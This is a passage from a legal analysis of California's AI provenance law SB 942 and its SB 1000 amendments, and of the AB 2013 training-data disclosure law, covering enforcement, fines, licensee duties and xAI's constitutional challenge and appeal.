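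The AI detection tool is now called a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the software reads marks. The latent disclosure must also say whether the system created or altered the content, which restores a little of the detail removed in August 2024. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting brightness do not require a mark. The entertainment exemption now covers only video games.

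Disability Rights California warned that a mark could present the words of people who use an AI voice because they cannot speak as synthetic, and reveal their disability. Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology. After that, the mark must state whether the system is assistive, which could also reveal the user's disability.

### One image under three versions

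In the table's example, someone uses a generator with three million monthly users to make a picture of an arrest that never happened. The example assumes that the provider complies and the marks are intact.

| | March 2024 text | 2024 act | After SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Required | Only if the user chooses it | Provider need not offer one |
| Hidden information | Metadata with AI origin, tool, date and time; also an imperceptible mark with no specified contents | Provider, system and version, date and time, unique identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the image |
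| Tool's report | How much of the image the provider's system made | Whether the provider's system created or altered it, and any system provenance data found | The same, except for minor changes; personal information only with that person's consent |

If the generator had only 40,000 users, the first two versions would not apply at all, and the third would apply in full.

The 2024 act required a latent disclosure only in content "created by" the system. If a user had the generator add police officers to a real photograph of a street, the provider could have argued that the altered photograph did not need one. SB 1000 covers both created and altered content.

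A stranger who sees the picture online may not know which company's tool to try. The registry in the March text would at least have listed the tools in one place, so TechNet was wrong to call it redundant. Common standards should help more, since one tool can then read marks from many providers. From January 2027, large platforms will have to check for provenance data and show what they find. If the person who posted the picture has removed the marks, the platform may find nothing. Neither the platform nor the provider has to warn viewers that an unmarked picture can still be AI-generated.

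## Enforcement and the constitutional challenge

SB 942 sets a fine and names the officials who can sue for it. AB 2013 does neither, so whether it can be enforced depends on a more general California statute and on the outcome of a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### The fine under SB 942

Under the version of SB 942 that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard, providers would pay a fee for the state registry, and the Department of Technology would issue regulations for it. Only the Attorney General could sue violators, for $5,000 per violation per day.

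The Legislature dropped the registry, the fee and the regulations, but it allowed more officials to sue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), city attorneys and county counsels can also bring cases, and a plaintiff who wins can recover legal costs. The wider authority to sue matters because the state Department of Justice may choose not to bring cases.

The fine stayed at $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider whose image generator omits the latent disclosure for 30 days would owe $150,000. A full year would cost $1,825,000, a small sum for a large AI company. The act doesn't specify whether a provider that also fails to offer a detection tool owes twice as much. An enforcer might argue that every unmarked image is a separate violation, although the daily rule suggests the Legislature meant to count days.

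### When a licensee removes the marks

The committee version used contract duties to prevent licensees from modifying a generator so that it stopped marking files, and the 2024 act kept that approach. The provider had to require by contract that the licensee keep the marking function, and had to revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering a breach. A licensee that kept using the generator after that faced a court order and legal costs, but not the $5,000 fine.

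SB 1000 replaced the contract duty with a series of notices, set out in the bill's text on CalMatters. When the provider grants a license, it must tell the licensee about the licensee's legal duties. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a warning. A licensee that receives a warning has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the licensee does neither, or sends no report, the provider must tell the Attorney General.

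A licensee's system can keep producing unmarked images for seven days after the provider discovers the problem, compared with four under the 2024 act. But a licensee that made an honest mistake can fix it without losing its license. SB 1000 also frees providers from any duty to monitor licensees. That is reasonable for a model that strangers can download, but providers that never check will rarely find violations to report.

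Any "violator" now owes the $5,000 penalty, and that term seems to include licensees. But the rule that counts each day as a separate violation lists only covered providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders. A licensee that ignores a warning for 30 days might therefore owe $5,000 instead of $150,000, unless its changes to the system make it a covered provider too.

SB 1000 adds a much larger fine, $50,000 a day until 2029, for falsely presenting a system as assistive technology to escape the marking rules. It also ends any lawsuit filed before September 30, 2026 over conduct that the new text allows. For example, a city attorney who sued in August because a provider offered no visible label would have to drop the case.

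### How the state can enforce AB 2013

In April 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that, because AB 2013 had no enforcement mechanism, enforcement would probably rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful business practices, including violations of other statutes. The Attorney General and some local prosecutors can seek a court order and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. AB 2013 does not count each day as a separate violation, as SB 942 does, so a court would have to decide whether one missing summary is one violation or many.

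Private individuals can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and they cannot recover damages. Someone who only wanted a more detailed summary would struggle to show such a loss. The industry coalition had asked the Assembly to rule out private lawsuits expressly. Staff saw no need, because bills don't usually list "actions that are not meant to be taken". This answer was weak because they had just pointed to a law that lets some private individuals sue.

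In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expected the Attorney General to decide whether to enforce the law this way. As of January 2026, the office had not issued guidance or begun enforcing the law.

### From a committee objection to a lawsuit

Chamber of Progress told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2024 that AB 2013 could reveal "important business information and strategies". The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument in the Assembly, saying that developers compete partly through their choice of data and that describing the data would reveal that choice.

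The Legislature responded by requiring only a high-level summary, but it did not let developers leave out trade secrets. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, a later California law on advanced AI models, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A similar clause in AB 2013 would have removed much of xAI's case, but it might also have allowed companies to redact almost everything of interest.

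xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day, xAI posted a limited summary that it said contained no secrets.

California argued that xAI had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company faced a credible threat of enforcement because it had published part of the information and wanted to publish no more, and the state would not rule out enforcing the law.

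In January, xAI filed *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), seeking to stop Bonta from enforcing the law until the case ended. To get the injunction, xAI had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. Judge Bernal denied the motion on March 4, 2026.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. xAI argued that its secrets included the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. In an example it gave, many developers might train on court websites, but one might also find useful material on the legal website Justia. If that developer had to name the source, its competitors could get the same material.

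xAI put the claim in two ways. The main argument was that publication destroys the owner's right to keep others out, which is an outright taking whatever the state's reasons. Alternatively, the law was a regulation so burdensome that it amounted to a taking. For that argument, courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI had begun developing its models in spring 2023, before Irwin introduced AB 2013, and said it had expected its data to stay secret.

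Judge Bernal accepted, in a passage quoted by Nathan and colleagues, that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but he found xAI's account too general. The company had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap. According to PPC Land, xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, differed in size from its competitors', or were cleaned in a distinctive way. Jai Jaisimha, Irwin's witness in 2024, had made a similar point about overlap.

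A company can't describe a secret in a public document without revealing it, which may explain the general language. But xAI cited court orders that had kept AI training data confidential in other cases, so it could presumably have asked for one and given the judge the details.

Other companies' summaries also weaken the claim. Sokhansanj points out that if Attorney General Bonta accepts descriptions as general as OpenAI's, xAI will have to show why its own summary would reveal more. Bonta could probably defeat much of the claim by saying that such summaries are enough, but then the law would give the public very little information.

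### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, even about facts. Courts apply tests of differing strictness to laws that compel disclosure, and three of those tests matter in this case.

| Test | What the state must show | Who favors it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | A law that directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
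| *Zauderer* (close to "rational basis" review) | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure that is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California and its supporters, who seek rational basis review on appeal |

xAI relied on a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, applied strict scrutiny to a law about social media companies' reports on content moderation. It also argued that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint, because it exempts security, aircraft and defense systems. That argument is weak. Exempting a system that flies aircraft doesn't favor anyone's opinions.

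xAI's other evidence of viewpoint discrimination came from the bill's legislative papers, which mention data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The judge replied that those words belonged to the California Labor Federation, not to any legislator, as the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show. He was right about the source. But xAI had also quoted the claim that disclosure would help "identify and mitigate biases", and in the analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, those are the staff's own words. Even so, helping people find bias is different from telling a developer what its model should say.

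According to PPC Land, Judge Bernal reasoned that AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public. Under a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, such a law generally faces strict scrutiny unless it regulates commercial speech. He found that AB 2013 probably does, because it gives customers information for choosing between products. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data.

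The judge also relied on the Legislature's stated aim of letting Californians make informed decisions about AI systems. The wording closely matches a sentence in the April 2024 staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which appears to have helped the state avoid strict scrutiny.

He then applied the test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about an electric utility's advertising. In his view, it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. But he added that further evidence might show that they had little value or that the state had demanded more than it needed. xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

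*Zauderer*, from 1985, concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without saying that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Judge Bernal was inclined to see AB 2013's disclosures as similarly factual, but he noted that the Supreme Court has made limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also wrote that xAI had requested this test, which is puzzling because the test is lenient and would help California. In its motion, xAI asked for strict scrutiny and did not list *Zauderer* among its authorities.

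The outcome could depend on which test the court applies. Under *Zauderer*, California could mostly argue that the summaries are factual and take little work to write. Under *Central Hudson*, it must show that the law actually helps consumers, and OpenAI's summary, which names no dataset, would make that harder. Vague summaries therefore strengthen xAI's speech claim, even though they weaken its trade-secret claim.

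### Vagueness

A law must give people fair notice of what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that a high-level summary could mean "100 words or 100 pages". It also objected to the phrase "including, but not limited to", as Chamber of Progress had in 2024.

Judge Bernal answered that xAI used the word "dataset" comfortably throughout its own complaint. He also thought a list of topics gave enough guidance even if it was not exhaustive, since the Ninth Circuit has upheld laws with no list. This is a reasonable answer to the constitutional question, but developers still can't tell from it how much detail to provide.

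xAI also noted that the law refers both to data used to "train" a system and to datasets used in its "development", which could be a larger group. The judge wanted more evidence on this, including evidence of what the Legislature intended. The analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee gives some support to the narrower reading. In a single sentence, staff describe the documentation as covering training data and the summary as covering datasets used in "developing" the system, with no hint that these are different groups.

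The judge declined to rule on whether AB 2013 covers systems licensed from other developers because xAI had not said that it had any such systems. He understood the company to be challenging the law only as applied to itself. But xAI had written in its motion that the law was vague "both facially and as applied", so it may have narrowed the claim later.

### The appeal

The judge refused an injunction, so California can enforce AB 2013 while the case continues. The judge held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which does not establish that the law is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's headline, which says the law likely doesn't violate the First Amendment, slightly overstates this ruling. xAI can still gather evidence and take the case to trial.

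The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit and, in its opening brief in May 2026, called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied in July that information to help consumers choose between AI products is "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, 2026, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*).

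The state defended the law under *Central Hudson* before Judge Bernal. On appeal, it sought the more lenient rational basis review, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The article warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for challenging these laws. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do them less damage.

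Several groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs supporting California. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argued for relaxed review of laws that provide accurate information about commercial products. The institute also saw no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdens xAI's speech, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

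MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports a warning from AI researchers and two policy organizations that undisclosed data can hide "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. This is a good reply to xAI's argument that consumers should look at test results instead of training data, because contamination makes those results misleading. But a summary as general as OpenAI's would not reveal contamination.

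Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled on another set of California disclosure requirements on November 9, 2026. The court allowed the state to require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The ruling shows that judges can rule on each disclosure requirement separately, though it doesn't show how the court will treat training data. Judges might, for instance, let California require developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data but not where their datasets came from.

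xAI's appeal reached its hearing on November 18. By November 28, the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* If the judges uphold the refusal, the case can continue before Judge Bernal with the law still in force. If they publish a ruling on which First Amendment test applies, federal trial courts in nine western states will have to follow it.
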